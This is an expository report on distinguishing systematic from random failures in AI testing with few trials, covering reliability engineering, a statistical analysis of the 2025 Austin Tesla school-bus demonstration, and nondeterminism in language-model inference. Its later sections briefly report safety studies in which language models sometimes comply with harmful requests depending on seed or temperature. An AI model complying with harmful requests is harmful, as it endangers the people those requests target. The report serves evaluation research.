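# Telling systematic failures from random ones when AI systems are judged on small trials

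## What makes a failure systematic, deterministic or random

Developers, regulators and outside researchers test AI systems by running them on chosen inputs and judging the results. The system may be a language model answering a question, an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) or the driving software of a car. When a system fails, the testers usually rerun the test a few times. Someone then has to decide whether the failure came from a flaw that will return whenever the same conditions do, or from chance, in which case it could as easily have happened on some other test.

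A few runs often cannot show whether a failure is systematic or random, but a few are often all that evaluators have, because runs take time and money and road accidents cannot be repeated on demand. "Systematic or random?" also combines two questions, and answering one does not answer the other: how often the system fails on one fixed input, and how its failures are spread across different inputs.

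### One input and many inputs

A trial, or run, is one execution of a test that ends in a pass or a failure. A repeat is another trial of the same test with every recorded condition unchanged. A variant is a version of the test in which the tester has changed something on purpose, such as the wording of a question, the speed of a car or the lighting.

The failure probability of an input x, written p(x), is the share of repeats on x that would fail in the long run. For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this the elicitation probability of a query: the chance that an output sampled in reply to it has some specified behaviour. The overall failure rate, P, is the average of p(x) over the inputs that the system meets in a stated kind of use, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. If q(x) is the share of use that input x makes up, then

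P = Σ q(x) p(x), summed over all inputs x.

A single p(x) is a poor guide to P. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a query without changing its meaning shifted the probability of a harmful answer.

Suppose two systems each have a 10% chance of failing on a randomly drawn input. System A has a 10% chance of failing on every input, while System B always fails on a tenth of inputs and never fails on the rest. Running each system once on a hundred randomly drawn inputs cannot distinguish them, because each run has a 10% chance of failing in either case. Repeating the inputs that produced failures can, because A will fail again 10% of the time and B will fail every time.

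Real systems fall between these extremes. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), twelve language models each attempted 73 aircraft emergency tasks three times. Two of them had almost the same success rate, qwen3.7-max at 58.9% and gemini-3.5-flash at 59.4%, but qwen3.7-max succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of the tasks and gemini-3.5-flash on 42.5%. For each model, that share would have been about a fifth if failures were spread evenly over the tasks, like system A's, and about 59% if they behaved like system B's.

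### Flaws that show themselves only sometimes

A failure is systematic if a describable condition makes it much more likely and it returns when the condition returns. A deterministic failure is the extreme case, in which p(x) is 1. A stochastic failure appears in some repeats and not in others under the same recorded conditions. A failure can be both systematic and stochastic. For example, a hypothetical system C fails on 30% of runs when the question contains a negation and never otherwise. A third of its inputs contain a negation, so its overall failure rate is again 10%.

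| System | Where it fails | P | Chance that a repeat of a failed run also fails | Failure rate if the majority of three runs decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of runs, on every input | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| B | every run, on a tenth of inputs | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| C | 30% of runs, on a third of inputs | 10% | 30% | 7.2% |

Stochastic failure is common in current agents. In *AeroCopilotBench*, which ran each model three times on each task, 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%) had both successes and failures. The models could often perform the steps they had missed. For ten of the twelve models, more than half of the steps omitted in a failed run appeared in at least one of the same model's other two runs of that task.

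*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on mortgage applications, also provides good evidence of systematic failure. It paired each question with two different sets of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right; for the other models the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Toles and colleagues concluded that the overwhelming majority of errors came from consistent false beliefs and not from chance. The ratios establish that errors cluster on particular questions, but not that a model gets those questions wrong every time. A model that failed on 70% of runs with a fifth of the questions, and on 1% of runs with the rest, would have a ratio of about 11 even though chance affected every answer.

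Sometimes the condition is oddly specific. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated very many versions of simple arithmetic problems by swapping the names and numbers. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b-low involved the fraction 2/7. This is a share of the failures, not the failure rate on versions involving 2/7. Failures also became more concentrated when the majority answer was taken over more runs, as the table would lead one to expect, because voting removes errors that occur in a minority of runs on an input and leaves those that occur in most.

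### What engineers mean by systematic and random

Safety engineers used these words long before language models existed, and with a different meaning. Their field, functional safety, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and ISO 26262 is the counterpart for road vehicles. The IEC's Electropedia entry *systematic failure* (2014) defines such a failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation.

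IEC 61508 contrasts systematic failure with random hardware failure, in which a part degrades and fails at an unpredictable time. Ladkin (2018) reproduces the notes to both definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*. Because parts wear out at different times, a large population of equipment fails at a predictable rate, even though nobody can predict when a particular unit will fail. Replacing a worn part fixes a random hardware failure, but maintenance that leaves the design unchanged will usually not fix a systematic one. Ladkin remarks that "random" here means that the equipment breaks and does not have its statistical meaning.

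*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies a car's sensor faults along these lines. It treats a light detector's loss of sensitivity with age as a random hardware failure, and a crash of the sensor's firmware as a systematic failure.

IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety-related system as systematic unless it is a random hardware failure. Taken literally, this includes the wrong answers of a language model that fails in one run out of ten, on no particular kind of question, because its software selects words partly by chance. An engineer may therefore call these failures systematic and a statistician may call them random without disagreeing about the facts.

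The two categories also leave out failures of a sensor that works as designed but cannot see through fog. A separate vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits, which cause failures under certain outside conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, lists "output insufficiencies" alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. In this report's terms, the failure in fog is systematic because one can describe the condition and recreate it.

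### Bugs that vanish on retry

Programmers make a similar distinction. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied failures of fault-tolerant computers sold by his employer, Tandem. He separated Bohrbugs, which are solid like the Bohr atom and cause a failure on every retry, from Heisenbugs, which go away when someone looks for them. A Heisenbug typically needs a rare coincidence, such as two processes accessing the same data at the same instant or a counter being full. Conditions have changed slightly by the retry, so the operation succeeds.

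Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing and months of use have removed the bugs that cause a failure every time. His one experiment used the error logs of a print-queue program on several dozen systems. Whenever a process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. The retry failed for one of the 132 software faults.

The proportion comes from a single, well-tested program and may not carry over to newer software. Still, the other 131 faults did not recur on the second attempt, and Gray counted them all as software faults, so a clean retry does not rule out a fault in the software. Many such bugs might cause a failure every time if someone could restore the exact timing and memory contents. They look random because the recorded conditions leave those details out, so p(x) depends partly on how much the tester has recorded.

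### Why deterministic faults look random in use

Even a program with no element of chance, run from the same starting state, fails at irregular and unpredictable times. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a neural network that detects No Entry signs from a taxiing aircraft. The network does not change after training, and it always gives the same response to the same image, right or wrong. But the images it receives depend on where the aircraft goes, the weather and the light. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This is the formula for P with every p(x) equal to 0 or 1.

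On randomly drawn inputs, system B gets through ten in a row without a failure 35% of the time and thirty in a row 4% of the time, exactly as system A does. An observer who sees only when the failures occurred cannot tell that each one had a fixed cause.

P also changes when the system's use changes. If the inputs that system B fails on make up 10% of its tests but only 1% of its daily use, its failure rate drops from 10% to 1% even though the system is the same. Using it in less familiar conditions can raise the rate.

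### Whether a design fault has a probability

Many engineers object to assigning odds to software faults. They argue that a program either contains a fault or does not, and that a fault is something to find and remove. Similarly, according to the notes in IEC 61508, the rate of systematic failures cannot be quantified accurately because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. Ricque (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, objected that a failure means the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or the hardware has broken, and that a single probability combines all three.

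Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, made the fullest case against treating software failures as a Bernoulli process, a model in which every trial has the same chance of failure whatever happened in earlier trials. They describe a program that adds one to a counter at each run. It succeeds 65,535 times, then fails when the counter returns to zero, with no warning in the record of earlier runs. Another program mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then broken down on 29 February 2020.

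Reliability theorists accept that the same program in exactly the same circumstances will fail in the same way. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that "systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault turns into a failure. The series of failures that users experience is still uncertain, because nobody knows which inputs will come next or which of them the program will get wrong. Anyone who knew which inputs the program would get wrong could use that knowledge to repair the fault.

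In *Letter to the Editor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) replied to Daniels and Tudor that a test that never samples the relevant dates is a textbook mistake and no reason to abandon statistics. Ladkin (2022) addressed the counter in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. A trial has a starting state, an input and an outcome, and if the tester resets the memory before each trial, earlier runs cannot affect later ones. If the memory carries over, the Bernoulli model does not apply.

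The theorists have the stronger case in principle, because a design fault does have a failure probability once someone has stated how the system will be used. But that probability can be hard to establish. Even Littlewood and Strigini hold that no one can demonstrate a failure rate of around one in a billion per hour before a system enters service. For general-purpose AI, often no one has even stated the use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risk of such models is intractable to evaluate without a defined range of operating conditions, which amounts to saying that nobody knows q(x). She adds that methods built for random failures do little to uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. The theorists' reply does not answer this objection, because even an accurate failure rate does not identify the cause.

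### Repairing, accepting or testing further

If testers can name the condition that triggers a failure, they can ask for a repair and then check it by recreating the condition. Running the system again, or replacing a part with an identical one, will not remove the cause. Systems B and C should both be repaired and checked this way, although C's failure is harder to observe as it happens.

If no condition stands out, or the failures are rare and mild enough, it may be sensible to accept a failure rate. The main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, with a hard-wired backup, and Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Gray cites a Tandem study that advised customers to install a software fix between major releases only if the bug was actually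 causing stoppages, because changes introduce new faults. Retrying was a simpler protection, and it worked because the processes detected their own errors and stopped. When a language model gives a wrong answer with no outward sign of trouble, nothing triggers a retry.

Often the evidence doesn't support either course yet. Suppose a system fails once and then passes three repeats on the same input. System B could not have produced that record. System A would pass all three repeats 73% of the time and system C 34% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the failure was an ordinary slip or a flaw with a trigger. With more repeats, the testers could estimate p(x) for that one input more precisely. They could also set an upper limit on it with a confidence bound, which comes from a method that is wrong in at most a stated share of uses. They would have to change the input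 to find out whether negation, or anything else, is the trigger.

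## What repeated runs of one test can show

In June 2025, campaigners in Austin, Texas, ran the same road test eight times with a Tesla that was driving itself. Each time, the car drove past a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized mannequin. Because the trial is small and every run failed, it is a convenient case for working out what we can learn from repeated runs about p(x), the probability of failure on the repeated input.

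### The Austin demonstration

The car was a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers, brakes and changes lanes along a route the driver enters. The Dawn Project (2025), a public safety advocacy group, organised the event with the protest groups Tesla Takedown and ResistAustin. The Dawn Project reported that the car ran software version 13.2.9 and that the event took place on a street corner by Mueller Park at 11 a.m. on 12 June, with dozens of attendees and journalists watching.

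The organisers had an interest in seeing the car fail. The Dawn Project and Tesla Takedown were calling for a boycott of Tesla, and they picked the date because Bloomberg had reported that Tesla's robotaxi service would start in Austin that day. Dan O'Dowd, who founded the Dawn Project, is also chief executive of Green Hills Software, which supplies software to car brands (Dnistran, *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, 2025). According to Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies*, his company offers a competing automated driving system. These interests bear on which test the group chose and how much publicity a pass would have received, but they don't change the arithmetic of eight failures.

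According to the Austin Chronicle, Arthur Maltin, the group's coordinator, borrowed the car through Tesla's 48-hour test-drive offer, and the organisers rented a school bus for the day. Maltin entered a route that circled the neighbouring streets and ended beside the bus, then sat in the driver's seat without touching the wheel or the brakes. According to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?*, the bus stood in the other lane a few hundred yards away. Its driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended the stop arm after the car began accelerating to 25 miles per hour, and a volunteer put the mannequin in the car's path.

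Reports of the day differ on several details. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* counted six runs, not eight. Dnistran put the speed at about 20 miles per hour. Most reports describe a mannequin, but CleanTechnica's *Tesla Phantom Braking & Pedestrian Safety Concerns Continue* (2025) describes a cardboard cutout moving quickly out from behind a parked car.

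The disagreement about braking is more serious. Dnistran wrote that the car braked and came to a full stop, but too late to miss the dummy. According to The Austin Chronicle, the car did not slow as it approached the bus; it hit the mannequin, paused for a few seconds and then ran it over again. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* reported that the system classified the dummy as a pedestrian but still did not slow down. The Dawn Project (2026) said in a statement accompanying a report to Congress that the software had not braked in any of the runs. A car that brakes at the moment of impact or just after would fit the reporters' descriptions fairly well, but not the group's claim that it never braked.

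Braking matters because each run contained two failures: the car passed a bus that the law required it to stop for, and then it hit the dummy. Dnistran reported that some viewers of the videos objected that a human driver could not have stopped in time either. If so, the collision depended partly on when the volunteer released the dummy. CleanTechnica largely accepted this objection but replied that it does not explain why the car did not stop for the bus. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour takes about 16 seconds to cover 200 yards, so if the distances in the Streetsblog account are right, the software had ample time to respond to the lights. In all these reports the car passed the bus every time, so that failure is better documented than the collision and is the one worth counting.

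Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, requires a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over at all times, and it lists interactions with pedestrians among the situations that may call for intervention. Carscoops argued that an attentive driver would have stopped for the bus, which "effectively makes it operator error". That is a reasonable view of who would be to blame for a crash, but the eight runs measured only how the software behaves when the driver leaves the controls alone. An attentive driver would presumably prevent many of the collisions, but the Austin runs did not measure how many.

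### What eight failures rule out

If every repeat fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is p^n. Eight runs on one morning with one car may not be independent, and dependent repeats carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

The formula can test the idea that the car was merely unlucky. If the software failed at such a bus 10% of the time, the probability of eight straight failures would be 0.1^8 = 10^-8, or one in a hundred million. At a failure rate of 30% it would be about one in 15,000, and even at 50% it would be only one in 256.

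To find the upper limit of the excluded values, we can solve for the p at which eight straight failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting p^8 = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.69, which is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on p(x). If the true value were below 0.69, fewer than one in twenty series of eight runs would consist entirely of failures. The 95% is not the probability that p(x) exceeds 0.69 in this case, which can't be calculated without an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand.

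With the six runs that NewsNation counted, the bound would be 0.61, so the dispute over the number hardly matters. Longer series raise the bound slowly:

| Failures without a pass | 95% lower bound on p(x) | Chance of this series if p(x) is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 66% |
| 29 | 0.90 | 23% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 299 | 0.99 | less than 0.0001% |

Each halving of the distance between the bound and 1 takes roughly twice as many runs. Software that fails 10% of the time would fail three times in a row only once in a thousand sets of three runs, so a handful of runs can rule out bad luck. But no finite number of runs can prove that the car always drives past the bus. Software that stopped for the bus once in a thousand approaches would still fail all of 299 runs 74% of the time.

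For many decisions, it doesn't matter whether a system fails always or usually. A car that drives past a stopped school bus on 69% of approaches needs repair as much as one that does so every time. The difference matters when engineers check the repair. If the old software always failed, a single success under the same conditions shows that something has changed. If it failed 69% of the time, unchanged software would still succeed twice in a row about one time in ten.

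### "Always" as a hypothesis

Bayesian statistics can measure how strongly a run of failures supports the belief that a test always fails. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities that express what someone believed before the test, and updates it with the data.

Pierre-Simon Laplace took this approach in 1774 with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. From it he derived the rule of succession: after n results of one kind and none of the other, the probability that the next will be of the same kind is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight failures in eight runs, the ninth run has a 9/10 chance of failing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts Laplace's own example, the sunrise. He took the sun to have risen 1,826,213 times, so the rule gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it will not rise tomorrow.

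Laplace's rule gives sensible predictions for the next run but strange ones for long series of runs. After n failures in n runs, the probability that the next m runs will all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After eight failures, the chance that the next nine runs will all fail is only 1/2, and it shrinks towards zero as m grows. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) concludes that under a uniform prior the hypothesis "always" has probability zero, however long the unbroken streak, because the prior spreads its weight over a continuous range and gives none to any single value, including 1. Harold Jeffreys complained in 1939 that such low confidence in a general law "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's" (quoted in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, 2023).

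Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had already proposed a remedy in a 1921 paper, where they argued that a general law should have its own prior probability, separate from the probability spread over all the other values. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea to three articles that Jeffreys and Wrinch published between 1919 and 1923. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned it into a formula in 1932.

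The calculation is short. If the test always fails, n failures in a row have probability 1. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, their probability is the average of p^n over that range:

∫ p^n dp, from 0 to 1 = 1/(n + 1).

The data are therefore n + 1 times as probable under "always" as under the uniform alternative. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the odds after the test. Eight failures multiply the odds on "always" by 9. A single pass reduces them to zero, because a test that always fails cannot produce one, and further failures cannot raise them again.

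How strongly someone should believe "always" after the runs depends on how strongly they believed it before. Someone who gave it a 50% chance beforehand should finish at 90%. A starting probability of 10% rises to 50%, and one of 1% rises to only 8%. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, explained in 1847 that probabilities based on repetition alone are minimums, which other knowledge can raise. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote the passage and note that Laplace also recognised that his rule did not apply where background knowledge made a general law plausible.

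The background knowledge in the Austin case is of uneven quality. Maltin told NewsNation that FSD is not programmed to stop at school-bus stop signs. If he was right, the car would pass the bus on every approach, and a high prior on "always" would make sense. But he was a campaigner describing another company's software. Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025) reprinted the release notes for the next major version, which list improved handling of school buses. This suggests that the older software had some way of handling them, though release notes are weak evidence of how a program works. A high prior would be harder to defend for the collision with the dummy. A volunteer moved the dummy by hand, so the timing must have varied a little from run to run, and a small difference can decide whether a late-braking car stops in time.

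The result also depends on the alternative to which "always" is compared. A uniform prior gives a failure probability of 5% as much weight as one of 95%, and much of the factor of 9 comes from evidence against the low values. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula, n/α + 1, in which α is 1 for the uniform prior and larger values shift the alternative towards 1. With α = 9, the alternative is that the test usually fails, with an average failure probability of 90%. Eight failures then favour "always" by a factor of only 1.9, so someone who already suspected that the test usually fails learns little about whether it always does.

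Testers may care more about whether a test has a fixed result, pass or fail, than about whether it always fails. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys allowed for this by reserving part of the prior for both extremes, where no runs fail or all do. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that when the two extremes share that part equally, the Bayes factor in favour of a fixed result is (n + 1)/2 after n failures in n runs. It equals 1 after one run, so a single failure is no evidence that the failure is deterministic. After eight failures in eight runs, it is 4.5.

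### Leaving out the failure that prompted the repeats

According to Streetsblog USA, the volunteers ran the test once, saw it fail and then ran it seven more times in case the first result was a fluke. If that is what happened, the first failure should not count towards the bound. They repeated the test only because it failed, so the series would start with a failure whether p(x) was high or low, and only the later runs help distinguish a high value from a low one. Seven failures out of seven give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/7), or about 0.65.

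The mistake does more damage in shorter series. Suppose a developer has a thousand different tests, each of which fails on 10% of runs. Running each test once produces about a hundred failures. The developer repeats those hundred tests once, and about ten fail again. Someone who counts both failures will calculate a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% for each of these ten results and may announce ten systematic flaws. But the first failures were already known when the developer chose which tests to repeat. Only the second run's 10% chance of failing is relevant, so chance alone would produce about ten repeat failures in a hundred tests.

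A Bayesian analysis can include the first failure if the prior describes the tests as they stood before anyone ran them. For a system that passes most of its tests, such a prior puts most of its weight on low failure probabilities, so a uniform prior would be too pessimistic. Dropping the first failure is simpler and doesn't require choosing such a prior.

It is unclear whether the rule applies to Austin. The Austin Chronicle described a pile of eight dummies, which suggests that the organisers had come prepared for a series of runs. If they had decided on eight runs beforehand, all eight count. A cautious reader can use seven, which lowers the figure only from 0.69 to 0.65.

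The group had warned publicly since November 2022 that FSD would overtake stopped school buses, and O'Dowd told Streetsblog USA that he had run dozens of similar tests in other states. Those earlier failures explain why the organisers chose a school bus, and they are also left out of the count. The new runs still measure p(x), how often this test fails, even though the test was picked for its bad record. Using them to estimate P, the overall failure rate, would badly distort the result, because nobody drew this situation at random from everyday driving.

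Unreported passes would distort the result more than a miscounted first failure. If the car had stopped for the bus during a rehearsal under the same conditions and the group had left out that run, the bound would be too high and "always" would be false. The journalists on the street make it less likely that a pass was left out on the day itself, but they could not vouch for runs on earlier days.

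### One pass among the failures

Suppose the car had stopped for the bus once and driven past it seven times, in a series of eight runs that the organisers had planned in advance. Bad luck would still be a very implausible explanation, because a car with a 10% chance of failing on each run would fail seven or more times in only about one in 1.4 million such series. The single stop would also show that the car doesn't always fail, but its failure probability could still lie anywhere in a wide range between 10% and 100%.

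The usual two-sided 95% interval for seven failures in eight runs extends from about 0.47 to 0.997. Its lower end is the value of p at which seven or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which seven or fewer would. Because this method splits its 5% error between the two ends, 0.47 is not directly comparable with the one-sided bound of 0.69 for eight failures in eight runs. The comparable one-sided bound for seven failures is 0.53, so after a single pass the testers can say with confidence only that the car fails at least about half the time.

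One pass in eight runs rules out the claim that a system always fails a test, but it counts only slightly against the claim that the system nearly always fails. If the failure probability p(x) were 0.99, seven failures and one pass would have a probability of 7.5%, compared with 11% under a uniform prior. This is one reason to treat claims of certainty with care when the practical question is whether a failure is very common.

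Testers should decide which runs are valid from the set-up, before they look at the results, and apply the same standard to passes and failures. People are often tempted to explain away a lone pass, for example by saying that the bus driver was slow to extend the stop arm or that the car took a slightly different line. Such explanations may be true, and a run with the wrong set-up is not a repeat. But testers who look for faults only in the passes will discard those runs and keep failures that had the same faults.

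Dnistran mentions a video in which a Tesla using FSD stopped for a child who was about to cross. Years earlier, Teslarati had reported that owners with a beta version of FSD were running their own tests to rebut the Dawn Project's claims. Passes like these would refute the statement that FSD never stops for children, but they don't change the estimate of p(x) for the Austin test, because they come from other streets, other set-ups and, in the owners' tests, older software.

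### Stopping when the answer is clear

Eight runs were more than the organisers needed to rule out bad luck. They could have decided when to stop by using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It suits expensive trials because testers check the evidence after every run and stop as soon as it is strong enough.

Testers first choose two failure probabilities to tell apart, such as 10% and 90%, and the risk of error they will accept in each direction, such as 5%. They then keep a ratio that starts at 1. After each run, they multiply it by the probability of that result under the higher failure rate divided by its probability under the lower one. With 5% error risks, they decide for the higher rate when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and for the lower rate when it falls to 1/19. Until then, they keep running the test.

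If the two possible failure rates are 10% and 90%, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of 90% by 0.9/0.1 = 9. One failure raises the ratio from 1 to 9, which is not enough to decide between the rates, but a second straight failure raises it to 81, which is enough. A pass divides the ratio by 9, so a failure followed by a pass returns it to 1.

| Failure probabilities to tell apart | Effect of a failure on the ratio | Effect of a pass | Straight failures needed |
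|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | × 9 | ÷ 9 | 2 |
| 50% and 95% | × 1.9 | ÷ 10 | 5 |
| 90% and 99% | × 1.1 | ÷ 10 | 31 |

The closer the two rates are, the less each failure raises the ratio. When the rates are 50% and 95%, four failures bring the ratio to 13 and a fifth brings it to about 25. A pass after the fourth failure would lower the ratio so much that the testers would need five more failures in a row to reach a decision. The seven repeats in Austin were enough for either of the first two comparisons but far too few for the third.

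The count starts with the first repeat and excludes the original failure. Testers who find a failure by chance therefore need two more, three in all, to choose between failure rates of 10% and 90%.

The test selects one of the two rates the testers named, even when both are wrong. If the true failure probability is 50%, a test of 10% against 90% will favor each of them half the time. So two straight failures are good evidence against rare bad luck, but they are poor evidence that the failure probability is as high as 90%.

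Wald's thresholds allow for repeated looks at the data, but the confidence bounds given earlier assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance. A tester who keeps running the test until it fails three times in a row, and then reports only those three runs, will eventually get that result from any system that fails at all.

### What the eight runs leave open

The bound of 0.65 or 0.69 applies only to tests at one intersection on a June morning, with a bus in the other lane, one kind of dummy, one borrowed car and FSD 13.2.9.

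Eighty straight failures under those conditions would have raised the bound to 0.96, but they would not have shown whether the system also fails in rain, on a different street or with the bus facing the other way. Testers can learn that only by varying the test.

The software has also changed since the eight runs. Electrek reported the release of version 14 in October 2025, and the runs cannot show whether its changes to school-bus handling worked. In April 2026 The Dawn Project maintained that the versions then on the road still drove past buses with their stop signs out, but testing that claim would require new runs. Even in June 2025, it was unclear how far the result applied to the robotaxis that had prompted the demonstration. NewsNation reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said they would use different software from FSD, while Dnistran reported that he said it was the same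 as in any new Model Y.

The runs also do not identify the cause. O'Dowd told Streetsblog USA that he did not know why the software failed. If version 13.2.9 did not respond to school buses at all, it would have driven past one in any town. If it could not detect the stop arm from that angle, moving the bus a few yards might have made the car stop. Either cause would be expected to produce eight failures in eight identical runs.

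## Why the same test gives different results

The formulas for repeated runs assume that every repeat fails with the same probability, independently of the others. The model, the websites, tools or roads it deals with, and whoever grades the result can all break that assumption. Repeats can also agree more often than independent runs would, which makes a short series look more convincing than it is.

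### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j.

T is the temperature, which the tester or user sets. If one token scores 1 point higher than another, the model is 2.7 times as likely to pick it at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and about 22,000 times at 0.1. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

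The random draws depend on a starting number called a seed, so changing the seed can change a test's result. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model.

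The binomial formulas still apply to this kind of randomness if every repeat uses a fresh seed and nothing else changes, because the repeats are then independent and p(x) stays fixed.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

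Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The tiny differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. An identical batch would produce identical answers, but users cannot see or control what else the server is processing. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to arithmetic routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

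Fixing the seed therefore does not guarantee the same answer. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random draws, and the numerical differences need a separate remedy. That remedy slows inference, by an average of about 34% in results the research group LMSYS reported in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the tokens a small Qwen model chooses. Rerunning the texts one at a time changed none of its 32,640 token choices, while running them in batches of 32 changed 62, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two candidate tokens scored less than 0.05 apart. At that rate of change, a 400-token answer has a 53% chance of containing at least one changed token.

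At higher temperatures, rounding also shifts the probabilities the software samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the shift was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1. So p(x) itself can change slightly with the server's load.

A change in wording does not always change the verdict, though. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared small models' responses to the same prompts under different batch conditions, all at temperature zero. In the first study, a reviewer read 63 responses that automatic scoring had marked as possible changes and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as marking a reworded refusal as a change. After this correction, the rate of real changes was about 0.16% of all cases.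 Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had seemed to change, and 22 changed again with ordinary arithmetic but none did with batch-independent arithmetic. This is strong evidence that batching caused those changes, but the effect on these models' refusals was small.

### A stress test at temperature zero

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrowed the idea of stress-testing from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. In the first part of the study, Broadwater ran a set of safety prompts repeatedly on one small model, Google's Gemma 3N E4B. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

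The 5.5% does not establish that the models behaved non-deterministically, although Broadwater takes the failures at temperature zero as a sign that they did. The figure is an average over prompts, so a prompt that fails on every run adds to it without any variation between runs. A second paper on the same experiment, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports that models switched between refusing and complying on some prompts. Results therefore did vary between runs, but how much of the 5.5% came from that variation is unknown.

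The second part tested four models on about 90 other prompts. Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 when Broadwater ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. With 100 runs of each prompt at the same temperature, the published shares of safe and half-credit answers work out to a score of about 0.88. Extra runs make an average more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it, and under the binomial model the gap is far too large for chance. Something other than the number of runs must have differed, perhaps the grading. Broadwater also warns that server effects may make the repeats dependent on one another.

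### Web pages, simulators and test tracks

An agent's test results depend on everything the agent interacts with. A web page may have changed since the last run, a search may return different results, or a tool may time out. If one run leaves a file that the next run finds, the repeats are no longer independent. Small differences also grow, because an agent that opens a different page at its second step faces a different task at its third.

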